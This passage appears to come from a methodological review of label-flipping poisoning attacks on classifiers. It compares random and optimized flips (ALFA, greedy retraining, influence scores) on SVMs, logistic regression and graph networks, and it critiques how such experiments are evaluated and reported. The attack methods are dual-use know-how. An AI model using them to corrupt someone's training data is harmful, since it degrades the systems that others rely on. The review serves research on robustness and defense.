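| Optimized examples, classes paired by size | 50.2% | 27.9% |

With 10% flips, the strongest version lowers accuracy 5 points more than random flips do, but choosing the examples alone accounts for less than 1 of those points. With 30% flips, it accounts for about 10 of the 23 points. A fuller comparison would include random examples with paired classes, since pairing may help by a different amount when the examples are random. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi compared their attack with the same number of random flips but drew the wrong labels for those flips at random, so their measured gap also combines the effects of choosing the examples and choosing the wrong labels.

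A fixed rule for assigning wrong labels needs checking. Lu and colleagues describe flipping handwritten digit labels by replacing $y$ with $10-y$. Taken literally, this leaves every 5 unchanged and turns 0 into 10, which is not a digit. Counting the labels that differ from the originals would reveal the unchanged 5s.

### How attackers choose flips

The nearest-first and furthest-first rules are cheap, but they ignore how the boundary will move after the flips.

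An attacker can test each flip by retraining. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes a greedy method for doing this. The attacker flips one label, retrains the model, records its loss on a separate validation set and restores the label. After doing this for every example, the attacker keeps the flip that gave the highest loss and searches for the next one with that flip in place. Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples, as in the paper's experiment, takes 1,810 training runs. With ten classes, each example has nine wrong labels to try, so the search would take nine times as many runs. The method can still miss pairs of flips that are harmful only together. The experiment included no random flips, so it doesn't show how much more damage chosen flips do.

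Xiao, Biggio and colleagues searched more broadly by growing several sets of flips at once. Their "correlated clusters" method starts from random single flips. At each step it retrains the model to test each of a random sample of possible additions, makes the most damaging one and drops the weakest set. If a set goes over budget, the method reverses the flip whose removal reduces the damage least. In their experiments this was often the strongest attack, but it was slow.

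ALFA avoids most of this retraining by looking for labels that fit the original model badly and the new model well. Let $f_0$ be the model trained on correct labels, and let $q_i$ be 1 if label $i$ is flipped and 0 if not. ALFA looks for the flips and the new model $f$ that minimize

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i\Bigl[(1-q_i)\bigl(\ell(y_i,f(x_i))-\ell(y_i,f_0(x_i))\bigr)+q_i\bigl(\ell(-y_i,f(x_i))-\ell(-y_i,f_0(x_i))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

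with at most $L$ flips. Solving this directly is hard because each $q_i$ must be 0 or 1, so ALFA allows values in between and alternates two easier steps:

1. Hold the new model fixed and choose the flips. This is a linear program, a problem in which both the objective and the constraints are linear. If every flip costs the same, sorting the examples by how much a flip lowers the objective solves it.
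2. Hold the flips fixed and train an SVM on the resulting labels. This is a quadratic program, the usual form of SVM training.

In the first round, ALFA sets all the new model's losses to zero, so it picks the flips that $f_0$ fits worst. These are flips of the examples that $f_0$ classifies correctly with the most confidence, so the first round is the same as furthest-first. After retraining, ALFA replaces flips that the new SVM cannot fit with flips that it can. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert report that ALFA usually converges within 5 to 10 rounds. ALFA does not maximize test error directly, so even a perfect solution to its optimization problem need not be the most harmful set of flips.

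A variant called ALFA-tilt tries many partly random sets of flips, training one model per set, and keeps the set that rotates the boundary most. The 2015 paper gives the rule as maximizing the cosine of the angle between the old and new boundaries. That would select the smallest rotation, so anyone reimplementing it should minimize the cosine instead.

Influence scores estimate the effect of a flip without retraining. For a model trained on $n$ examples, the estimated change in test loss from flipping label $i$ is

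$$-\tfrac1n\, g^\top H^{-1}\bigl(\nabla\ell(-y_i,f(x_i))-\nabla\ell(y_i,f(x_i))\bigr),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the test loss (its rate of change with each weight), $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss on one example. The attacker computes $H^{-1}g$ once, and after that each score takes only a multiplication of two vectors. For logistic regression, the bracket is simply $y_i x_i$. The weak point is that the attacker ranks flips one at a time and assumes that their effects add up, which becomes less accurate as the model moves away from where it started.

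For linear models trained by least squares, the effects of individual flips on the scores add up, because the fitted scores are a linear function of the labels. Lingam and colleagues used this to attack graph networks. They replaced the network with a linear model and found the flips that most reduce the linear model's total score for the correct classes. These flips are optimal for the linear model but only approximately optimal for the network. They also tried to optimize the labels against the network itself by following gradients back through 15 epochs of training, but this did less damage on average than the flips chosen with the linear model.

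El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi score flips during training. In each epoch, the attacker computes how correct labels would move the weights, then picks the wrong labels that cancel as much of this movement as possible. They prove that, for a single step of multi-class logistic regression, this choice is optimal by their measure of how far the step departs from the clean direction. The choice may not be optimal for the final model. The attacker also has to see the weights in every epoch.

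An attacker can also add up losses over a whole training run, as BadLabel does to attack neural networks. In each epoch, the attacker records the loss each example would have under each wrong label. The attacker then flips examples toward the labels with the highest totals. Examples that the network learns early and confidently get high totals, so the method resembles furthest-first.

The costs are very different. This table gives the number of models an attacker would train to choose 100 flips among 1,000 examples with two classes:

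| Method | Models trained to choose the flips |
|---|---|
| Nearest-first or furthest-first | 1 |
| Greedy retraining | 95,050 |
| Correlated clusters | at least 10,000 or so |
| ALFA | about 6 to 11 |
| Influence scores | 1, plus one large system of linear equations |
| Losses summed over epochs | 1 |
| Scores recomputed every epoch | none beyond the model under attack |

Any of these methods gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and the bound can be very loose. On a citation graph with about 169,000 papers, Lingam and colleagues tested an earlier attack called MG, which flips the labels with the largest gradients. With 5% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 66.7% after MG and 66.9% after random flips, so testing only MG would have shown almost no gap. Their own linear attack reduced accuracy to 48.2%, nearly 19 points lower than random flips did. It's worth running several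 methods and using the most damaging one at each budget.

The attacker should choose flips using different data from the test set. Lingam and colleagues tried every possible single flip on a tiny dataset with 19 training labels and three classes, 38 flips in all. The worst one lowered accuracy by about 17 points, from 81.3% to 64.4%. But each test set had only 55 examples, so a single prediction changed accuracy by almost 2 points. If the search used those same examples, part of the drop may be luck, and testing the same flip on a second test set would show whether it was.

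Certificates limit the worst case from the other side, by proving that no set of flips within a budget can change a prediction. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, built a classifier that takes a vote among models trained on randomly flipped labels. If each label flips with probability $q$ and the winning class gets a share $p$ of the vote, one of their bounds guarantees the prediction against $r$ adversarial flips whenever

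$$r \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}}{2(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

For example, if 99% of the votes agree when 40% of labels are flipped at random, the prediction is guaranteed against 19 adversarial flips. The guarantee covers the voting classifier, not an ordinary one. It also holds when the attacker chooses different flips for each test example, so Rosenfeld and colleagues' budgets can't be compared with those of an attacker who must use one set of flips for the whole test set.

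### The learner's settings

A learner's settings, such as an SVM's regularization constant $C$ and kernel width or a network's learning rate, affect how closely it fits wrong labels. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert used the same regularization constant for every dataset. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues chose $C$ and the kernel width separately for each dataset before flipping any labels, using cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and checks the model on the rest. Their values of $C$ for linear SVMs ranged from 0.0078 to 4, a factor of about 500, so differences in damage between datasets in their results may come partly from $C$.

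Keeping the settings fixed isolates the effect of the labels. But a real developer would tune the model on the available labels, including the flipped ones, and would try again if the results looked poor. Retuning can give a more realistic estimate, and it can greatly change the gap between the damage from random flips and the damage from adversarial ones. The search for settings has to be equally thorough for the clean, random and adversarial labels.

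The work on graph networks shows how much these choices can matter. Lingam and colleagues examined earlier studies of label poisoning in this field and identified six problems:

- The validation set, which developers use to choose settings, was much larger than the training set. On Cora-ML it had 500 labels against 140 for training.
- Studies did not report how much results varied between random splits of the data.
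- They tested only ordinary models and none designed to resist wrong labels.
- Their training sets had equal numbers from each class, although the full data did not.
- They kept settings that other researchers had tuned on clean labels.
- They left all the validation labels correct.

A developer with a clean validation set could train on it. When Lingam and colleagues did this with 20 correct labels per class, the network reached 85.3% accuracy on Cora-ML, regardless of any attack on the original training labels.

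They then corrected the problems and measured the attacks again. Switching from equal class sizes to random splits made the largest difference on average. It changed accuracy by up to 17 points for optimized attacks and by less for random flips. Two of the optimized attacks flipped labels between the most common classes. Random splits include more training examples from these classes, which helps the network learn them despite the flips.

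Retuning the network had the next largest effect. Trying only 20 combinations of settings restored much of the lost accuracy, especially for optimized attacks, and MG then did no more damage than random flips on Cora-ML at budgets of 5% and 15%. Retuning also changed the ranking of attacks. With 15% flips, an attack free to use all classes reduced an untuned network to 59.1% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for a version restricted to two classes. After tuning, the restricted version was stronger, which suggests that the unrestricted attack had exploited the default settings.

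Overall, the corrections weakened the attacks, although one correction, flipping labels in the validation set as well as the training set, made all the attacks stronger because the developer no longer had clean labels for choosing settings. On Cora-ML, the corrections reduced the damage from LAFAK, the strongest earlier attack, by about 9 points on average across models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2023), a shorter workshop paper, had reported differences of up to 19.37% on the same dataset.

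These corrections reduced the measured damage from optimized flips more than the damage from random flips, so the old set-up had exaggerated the gap. The evidence comes from a handful of attacks on graphs with few labels, and *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) still describes the subject as underexplored. But the problems with tuning and validation data could arise with any classifier.

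### Reporting the results

The damage gap and the budget ratio both depend on where they are measured, so it's best to plot accuracy against the number of flips, starting from zero, for both random and chosen flips. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert give the share of flips needed to reach 50% error, the level of guessing on their balanced test sets. The ratio is awkward to measure there because, if a curve flattens out near 50%, the last point or two of error may take many more flips. Measuring the ratio about halfway between clean accuracy and chance is more informative.

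Chance accuracy also limits how much damage flips can do. A balanced two-class model with 95% clean accuracy can lose 45 points before it does no better than guessing, while a ten-class model with the same accuracy can lose 85. Low clean accuracy leaves less room for damage. When Xiao, Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on two classes separated by a parabola, its error was high before any flips, so the attacks could add little. Dividing the damage by the difference between clean accuracy and chance makes such results easier to compare.

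An attack can push accuracy below chance. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert found that furthest-first did this to SVMs on several datasets when the budget was large. They point out that such a model has regained some predictive power, because reversing its answers would beat chance. A plot should mark chance accuracy so that readers don't mistake further drops below it for a more successful attack.

Factors can also mislead because they leave out the starting error, a problem that reporting the increase in percentage points avoids. Paudice and colleagues report that flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error on one dataset by 6.0. The error would have risen by 5 percentage points if it started at 1%, but by 40 if it started at 8%.

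Results vary with the split of the data, the random draw and, for networks, the starting weights. The limited size of the test set adds more uncertainty; with 800 examples, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 1.4 points. Using the same split and starting weights for all three models, and calculating the gap within each run, removes much of this variation. The report should then give the spread of the gap and define the error bars. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues drew bars of half a standard deviation for real datasets to keep their plots readable, so the results vary twice as much as a reader might assume.

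Some errors leave recognizable signs in the results:

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The baseline is the worst of several random draws | Random damage is clearly above zero after only one or two flips |
| The test labels contain random flips too | Accuracy falls in a straight line from the first flip, even for a model that should tolerate random flips |
| The attack is too weak | The adversarial curve lies close to the random curve or above it |
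| The attacker chose flips on the test set | Damage drops on a second test set |
| The attack exploits the learner's default settings | Retuning removes much more adversarial damage than random damage |
| The validation labels are all correct | Damage grows once the validation set has flips as well |
| The attack sends flips to one class and random flips go to all | The gap shrinks when random flips use the same wrong labels |
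| Some flips leave the label unchanged | The number of changed labels is below the budget, and one class may lose no accuracy |
| There are too few runs | Accuracy jumps up and down as the budget grows |

### Checklist

- State the number of flips, the size of the training set, and whether the flips replace labels or add examples.
- Use the same number and schedule of flips on both sides, and count the labels that changed.
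- Average the random damage over at least 10 draws, and give any worst draw separately.
- Add a baseline that matches the attack's class balance and wrong labels.
- Run several attacks, including furthest-first, and choose the flips without using the test set.
- Report results with fixed settings and with settings retuned on the flipped data.
- Keep the test labels clean, but let the flips reach any labels used for tuning.
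- Plot both curves with the chance line, and give the damage gap, the budget ratio and their spread over runs.

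## Support vector machines with straight and curved boundaries

Three studies published between 2012 and 2017 compared random and adversarial flips on support vector machines. In the 2012 study, reducing a linear SVM to guessing took about 1.5 times as many random flips as chosen ones, and reducing an SVM with an RBF kernel to guessing took about 2.4 times as many. Both figures are averages over ten quite different datasets, and they depend on the regularization constant $C$ and the kernel, which the studies set in different ways.

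### How much weight one label can carry

A trained SVM scores a new input $x$ by comparing it with the training examples:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\tilde y_i\,k(x,x_i)+b,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C.$$

Here $k$ is the kernel, $\tilde y_i$ is the label used in training, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight training gives to example $i$. The weight is zero for examples outside the margin and at most $C$ for the rest, so $C$ limits how much a single wrong label can change a score.

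Suppose any two of six positive training examples have a similarity (kernel value) of 0.8, and an attacker flips the label of one. This calculation leaves out $b$ and the rest of the data. If $C$ is 0.1, all six examples get the maximum weight of 0.1. The score at the flipped example is then $0.1\times(5\times0.8-1)=0.3$, so the SVM still classifies it as positive. If $C$ is 10, training fits every label by giving the flipped example a weight of 8.2 and the other five 1.8 each. A new input with a similarity of 0.95 to the flipped example and 0.8 to the others then scores $5\times0.8\times1.8-0.95\times8.2=-0.59$, so the SVM misclassifies it. With the low $C$, the same input scores about 0.3 and is classified correctly.

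Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM, and they proposed a kernel correction as a defense. If every label flips independently with probability $\mu$, the product of two examples' labels shrinks on average by a factor of $(1-2\mu)^2$. The correction multiplies the similarity between different examples by this factor and leaves each example's similarity to itself unchanged, which makes training spread the weights more evenly. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert later found that this correction worked against random flips but failed against ALFA. The correction assumes that labels flip independently, which isn't true when an attacker chooses the flips.

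Some of the same researchers later tested SVMs on six small datasets, with $C$ ranging from 0.001 to 100 (Demontis, Biggio and colleagues, 2017, *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination*). They flipped up to half the labels, either at random or with the ALFA-tilt attack, which tries to rotate the boundary. They compared the ordinary SVM, the kernel correction and two variants that weight the examples more evenly. The two variants did best at low values of $C$ and held up best against both kinds of flips. However, the best $C$ for each classifier differed between datasets, so lowering $C$ isn't reliably safer. A very low $C$ can also make an SVM underfit the clean data.

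Their two-dimensional illustration shows a larger effect but is harder to interpret. ALFA-tilt flips 18 of the 60 training labels. The ordinary SVM's error rises from 3% to 60%, worse than guessing, while the error of the infinity-norm SVM, which penalizes the largest weight, rises only from 3% to 15%. But Demontis and colleagues set $C$ to 1 for the ordinary SVM and to 0.01 for the infinity-norm one, so part of the advantage may come from stronger regularization, although the constants don't mean quite the same thing in the two methods. The test set also has only 40 examples, and the illustration has no random flips for comparison.

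### Flips needed to reduce an SVM to guessing

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tested random, nearest-first, furthest-first and ALFA flips on ten datasets. They trained SVMs on equal numbers of examples from two classes, with a regularization constant of 1, and measured the error on 800 balanced test examples. They repeated every measurement 60 times. The table gives the percentage of 200 training labels that each method had to flip to raise the error to 50%. The last row gives averages computed from their figures.

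| Dataset | Linear: random | Linear: furthest-first | Linear: ALFA | RBF: random | RBF: furthest-first | RBF: ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 43.7 | 27.1 | 29.8 | 31.5 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| acoustic | 41.5 | 18.8 | 17.3 | 16.3 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| connect-4 | 40.1 | 24.4 | 27.5 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| covtype | 37.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| dna | 42.5 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 31.6 | 17.0 |
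| gisette | 47.0 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 38.7 | 28.4 | 17.8 |
| ijcnn1 | 37.9 | 21.5 | 20.8 | 19.4 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| letter | 40.2 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 31.0 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| satimage | 45.4 | 29.8 | 25.5 | 41.8 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| seismic | 40.7 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| Average | 41.6 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 26.9 | 17.2 | 11.0 |

Dividing the average for random flips by the average for ALFA gives a budget ratio of 1.5 for the linear kernel and 2.4 for the RBF kernel. For individual datasets, the ratio runs from just under 1 (dna) to 2.4 (acoustic) with the linear kernel, and from 1.9 (satimage) to 3.5 (connect-4) with the RBF kernel.

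The table omits nearest-first flipping because it did less harm than random flips. It had to flip 71% of the labels on average to reduce a linear SVM to guessing, and 63% for an RBF SVM.

With the RBF kernel, ALFA needed fewer flips than the other methods on every dataset. The paper states that this is also true with the linear kernel, but there furthest-first needed fewer flips than ALFA on a9a, connect-4, letter and seismic, and the two tied on gisette. Their linear-kernel averages were almost the same, at 27.5% and 27.3%. ALFA's optimizer therefore had almost no advantage over furthest-first, which needs only one trained model and a sort, when the boundary was straight, but it saved more than a third of the flips when the boundary was curved.

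On dna with the linear kernel, ALFA needed slightly more flips than random choice did, 44.2% against 42.5%. An attacker can always copy a random draw, so the best possible attack needs no more flips than random choice does. ALFA failed to find that attack, so its result doesn't show that the SVM resists chosen flips on this dataset. With the RBF kernel, the same dataset has a ratio of 2.4.

### What the 50% mark hides

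These ratios are small partly because Xiao, Xiao and Eckert measured them at the point where the SVM does no better than guessing, which random flips reach anyway when about 50% of labels are flipped. ALFA reaches that point at 27.3%, so the linear ratio can't be much above 1.8, and the measured 1.5 is fairly close to that limit. With 20% of labels flipped, an SVM could lose almost no accuracy to random flips and a great deal to chosen ones, and still have a ratio below 2 when measured at the level of guessing.

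Reaching 50% error also represents very different amounts of damage, because some of the classifiers were poor before any labels were flipped. The plots for connect-4, covtype and ijcnn1 with the RBF kernel start at 35% error, which leaves at most 15 points to lose before the SVM is guessing. On covtype, ALFA needed to flip only 2.2% of the labels, or about 4 out of 200, and random flipping needed about 13, but the classifier barely worked to begin with. Gisette and satimage are better evidence of what flips can do to a useful classifier, because the linear SVM started with a much lower error on them. Reaching 50% error on those datasets took far more flips.

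Training sets of different sizes give different ratios. These averages, also computed from the published figures, cover all ten datasets:

| Kernel and training examples | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | ALFA | Budget ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 100 | 39.6% | 68.1% | 29.7% | 29.5% | 1.3 |
| Linear, 200 | 41.6% | 70.8% | 27.5% | 27.3% | 1.5 |
| Linear, 300 | 42.5% | 71.9% | 26.6% | 26.0% | 1.6 |
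| RBF, 100 | 17.5% | 45.7% | 11.4% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| RBF, 200 | 26.9% | 62.9% | 17.2% | 11.0% | 2.4 |
| RBF, 300 | 31.9% | 67.4% | 19.7% | 12.6% | 2.5 |

With the linear kernel, random flips needed a slightly larger share of the labels as the training set grew, while ALFA needed a slightly smaller one. Theory predicts both changes, since extra data repairs the damage from random flips but not from chosen ones. With the RBF kernel, both shares rose because the SVM was still improving quickly. Three hundred examples are far too few to show where either trend ends.

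### Why a curved boundary is easier to bend

In the table, chosen flips needed a much smaller share of the labels with the RBF kernel than with the linear one. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert attribute this to sparseness. The RBF kernel in effect places the examples in a space with infinitely many dimensions, where they lie far apart, so one flipped label has few nearby examples to offset it and moves the boundary a long way.

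The two-dimensional examples in the 2012 and 2015 papers make the difference easier to see, because both kernels are trained on the same data. The classes are separated by a straight line in one pattern and by a parabola in the other. The flip budget is 20 labels in both papers, which is 20% of the 100 training points in 2012 and 10% of the 200 in 2015. The table gives the test error. Its last column shows ALFA for 2012 and the most damaging of four optimized attacks for 2015.

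| Pattern and kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, straight, linear | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| 2012, straight, RBF | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| 2012, parabola, linear | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| 2012, parabola, RBF | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |
| 2015, straight, linear | 2.3% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 4.9% | 10.0% |
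| 2015, straight, RBF | 2.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% | 2.4% | 16.4% |
| 2015, parabola, linear | 25.5% | 25.8% | 25.0% | 26.8% | 27.5% |
| 2015, parabola, RBF | 2.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 2.9% | 21.8% |

The cleanest comparison is the straight pattern of 2015. Both SVMs start with the same error of 2.3% and both reach 5.5% under random flips, so a test with random flips would rate them as equally robust. The best attack then takes the linear SVM to 10.0% and the RBF one to 16.4%. The damage gap is 4.5 points for the straight boundary and 10.9 for the curved one. (The random figure is the worst of ten draws, so both gaps would be larger against average random flips.)

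A straight boundary can only shift or turn as a whole. To fit a cluster of flipped examples, a linear SVM has to move the line past everything in between, which misclassifies the correctly labeled examples there. An RBF SVM can curve its boundary around the cluster and leave the rest where it was. This misclassifies only correctly labeled examples near the cluster, and few of those remain if the attacker flips most of the examples there. On the 2015 parabolic pattern, flipping 10% of the labels did 19.3 points of damage to the RBF SVM. That is almost the full 20 points that this many flips could do to a learner that minimizes the number of training errors and has plentiful data.

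The linear SVM is too stiff to follow a parabola, and its clean error of 25.5% is higher than the RBF SVM's error under the worst attack. An attack can still make the linear SVM much worse. In the 2012 example, where the attacker could flip twice the share of the labels, ALFA turned the linear boundary on the parabolic pattern by almost 90 degrees and raised the error from 23.5% to 48.0%. These are single illustrations, though, and with 800 test points an error of 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point.

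Earlier research in robust statistics gave a reason to expect the opposite result. Researchers had proved that a small contamination of the data can have only a limited influence on an SVM with a bounded kernel, meaning one whose value never exceeds a fixed limit, and they recommended bounded kernels for that reason. The RBF kernel is bounded because its value never exceeds 1, whereas the linear kernel $x\cdot x'$ grows without limit as the examples move away from the origin.

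Xiao, Biggio and colleagues explain why a bounded kernel doesn't help against label flips. It defends against an attacker who can change features. With a linear kernel, such an attacker could place one example a thousand times further out than the rest and give it a thousand times the influence. An attacker who can only flip labels has to leave the examples where they are, and real examples are seldom that far out, so the bound does little to limit this attacker. The bound also applies to each label separately. Twenty flipped labels close together can still shift a nearby score by up to $20C$ from their own terms alone, and the kernel doesn't prevent an attacker from choosing such a group.

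### SVMs with tuned settings

The 2012 study used one regularization constant throughout, so some of the fragility it found could be due to badly fitted SVMs. In their 2015 study, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues removed much of this doubt by tuning $C$ and the kernel width $\gamma$ for each dataset. They took 500 training and 500 test examples from each of five datasets (dna, acoustic, ijcnn1, seismic and splice) and flipped up to 20% of the training labels.

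With 20% of the labels flipped, the optimized attacks raised the error to nearly 50% on most datasets, while random, nearest-first and furthest-first flips hardly reached 30%, a damage gap of around 20 points. The correlated-clusters attack, which grows several sets of flips at once, was the strongest overall and raised the RBF SVM's error to almost 50% on dna and seismic. ALFA and ALFA-tilt did about as well on acoustic and ijcnn1 in a fraction of the computing time. Unlike in 2012, the researchers drew the examples at random without balancing the classes. If one class is much rarer than the other, a classifier with an error near 50% does worse than one that always predicts the common class.

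Tuning removed most of the difference between the kernels, although the SVMs were still vulnerable. In 2012 ALFA needed less than half as many flips against the RBF kernel as against the linear one, but in 2015 the optimized attacks behaved similarly against both. The extra fragility of curved boundaries in the 2012 table may therefore be due in large part to settings that didn't suit the data.

The results for furthest-first changed even more. In 2012, it made RBF SVMs no better than guessing after flipping 17.2% of the labels on average. In 2015, it still did well against linear SVMs but had little effect on RBF ones. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues conclude that flips far from the boundary may not generally hurt a nonlinear SVM. In the two-dimensional example with the straight pattern, furthest-first raised the RBF SVM's error from 3.2% to 26.5% in 2012 but only from 2.3% to 2.4% in 2015.

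A lower $C$ can't be the reason. The 2012 study used $C = 1$, and cross-validation picked values of 1, 8, 8 and 64 for the RBF kernel on the four datasets that both studies used, so the tuned SVMs could give a wrong label at least as much weight as before.

The width of the kernel is a better candidate. If the kernel is much too narrow, every pair of examples has a similarity near zero, and the score of a new input is little more than the constant $b$. With 100 examples in each class, $b$ is zero, so the faint similarities that remain determine the prediction. Flipping four negative labels leaves 104 positives and 96 negatives. With $C$ at 1, the constant becomes $1-96/104$, or about 0.08, which is enough to outweigh the faint similarities. The SVM then classifies almost every new input as positive and gets half of a balanced test set wrong. Any four flips in the same class would do the same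 damage, however far the flipped examples were from the boundary.

Random flips can do this too, but more slowly. Thirteen of them typically leave the classes at about 103 to 97. Those numbers are close to the covtype row, where ALFA needed about 4 flips and random choice about 13. This explanation is a conjecture, because the 2012 paper doesn't report the kernel width. But it would account for both the fragility of the RBF SVMs in that study and their high clean error, and it would mean that tuning the width fixes both.

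The size of the training set is another possible reason, and here the 2012 figures offer some direct evidence. The share of labels that furthest-first needed against the RBF kernel rose steeply with the number of examples:

| Dataset | 100 examples | 200 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| acoustic | 4.1% | 10.2% | 13.7% |
| dna | 20.8% | 31.6% | 32.6% |
| ijcnn1 | 4.2% | 13.6% | 20.4% |
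| seismic | 6.4% | 13.5% | 16.4% |

The 2015 study stopped at 20% flips. At that level, with 300 examples, furthest-first would have fallen short of 50% error on dna and ijcnn1 even without tuning. On acoustic and seismic, the trend could have brought it close to 50% by 500 examples. Neither study varied the settings and the number of examples separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

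### Later measurements on SVMs

More recent work shows the effect of the settings more directly, but doesn't include random flips for comparison. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, trained RBF SVMs on 500 points arranged in two interlocking moons. They flipped the labels of the points furthest from a linear classifier's boundary. The table gives test accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

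| Settings | No flips | 5% flips | 10% flips | 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C=10$, $\gamma=0.5$ | 95.2% | 93.8% | 87.8% | 65.1% |
| $C=10$, $\gamma=1$ | 96.8% | 95.7% | 90.0% | 71.7% |
| $C=100$, $\gamma=10$ | 96.4% | 93.7% | 87.4% | 69.3% |

Raising both $C$ and $\gamma$ tenfold from the middle row added 2.2 points of damage at 10% flips and 2.0 at 25%. This agrees with the idea that a looser fit is safer, but damage at 25% was highest with the widest kernel, in the first row. At that flip rate, damage ranged from 25 to 30 points across the three settings, so the choice of settings mattered much less than the number of flips.

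The damage at 25% seems to conflict with the finding that flipping distant points doesn't harm RBF SVMs, probably because the researchers measured distance differently. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues measured it from the SVM's own boundary, while Bal and colleagues measured it from a straight line. The points furthest from a straight line lie together at the outer parts of the moons, so flipping a quarter of all labels relabels whole stretches of each class. An RBF SVM then learns those stretches as labeled. With the settings in the middle row, 25% flips did 25.1 points of damage, which is what the SVM would lose by getting the flipped regions wrong and everything else right.

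Some SVMs have lost little accuracy under heavy flipping. Bal and colleagues also trained one on 20,000 film reviews. Its features were the internal representations of RoBERTa, a language model they had fine-tuned on the same reviews. They flipped the labels of the reviews to which the language model's loss was most sensitive. Accuracy fell from 91.1% to 90.4% with 10% of labels flipped, to 88.9% with 25% and to 85.8% with 40%. The features already separated positive from negative reviews, and the training set was a hundred times the size of those in the 2012 table, both of which may have helped. But the attack targeted the language model rather than the SVM, so the flips may have done little more damage than random ones would have. The experiment had no random baseline to test this.

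*Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) reports an SVM whose accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong and then collapsed after 70%. The paper concludes that SVMs are remarkably robust to adversarial label flipping. A two-class SVM couldn't produce that curve by learning from its labels, because beyond 50% most of them are wrong. An SVM with more classes could if the flips were spread evenly over the wrong classes, since with four classes the correct label stays the most common until 75% have flipped. So the curve looks like the theoretical prediction for random flips, and it is little evidence of how well an SVM would withstand an attacker who concentrates the flips on one wrong class.

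At the other extreme, *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a finding by Zhang and Yang that linear SVMs degrade significantly when only 5% of the labels are flipped. This is compatible with the 2012 table, where it took 42% random flips or 27% chosen flips to reduce a linear SVM to guessing, because a classifier can lose several points of accuracy long before it is useless. Even for the same SVM, the percentage of flips that causes significant degradation and the percentage that reduces it to guessing differ by a factor of five or more.

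## Logistic regression and other linear classifiers

Like a linear SVM, logistic regression draws a straight boundary, but every training example affects it, including those far from the boundary. With labels 0 and 1, an example with features $x$, label $y$ and predicted probability $p$ contributes $(y-p)x$ to each weight update. A spam email that the model already rates as 99% likely to be spam contributes only $0.01x$. Relabeling it as legitimate changes the contribution to $-0.99x$, which is 99 times as large and in the opposite direction.

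Flipping the label of an example with feature vector $x$ changes the gradient of the training loss by $x$ or $-x$, so the effect of many flips depends on how well these vectors line up. Random flips largely cancel out, except along the line joining the two class means. A change in that direction often makes the model less confident without turning its boundary much. An attacker can look for flips that reinforce each other in a more harmful direction.

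### Random flips on digits and clothing

Khan and Abusaqer ran their random-flip experiment on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs in the same format. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy without flips | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
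| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Every figure comes from a single random seed and 2,000 test images, so an accuracy between 80% and 90% has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.9 points. The ups and downs in the random forest rows and the linear SVM's apparent recovery between 10% and 20% flips on Fashion-MNIST are well within that range. Logistic regression's accuracy losses are larger and grow steadily on both datasets.

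With ten classes and unlimited data, a learner that minimizes the number of training errors would lose no accuracy at 20% random flips. The linear models lost accuracy because they had too little data, because they minimize a convex loss, or both. Too little data is a likely cause, since a linear model with 784 pixels and ten classes has 7,850 weights, almost as many as the 8,000 training images. The linear SVM was also weak before any flips, whereas Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, report 92.5% accuracy for a multi-class linear SVM trained on all 60,000 MNIST images. The 7-point loss for logistic regression might therefore shrink with the full dataset.

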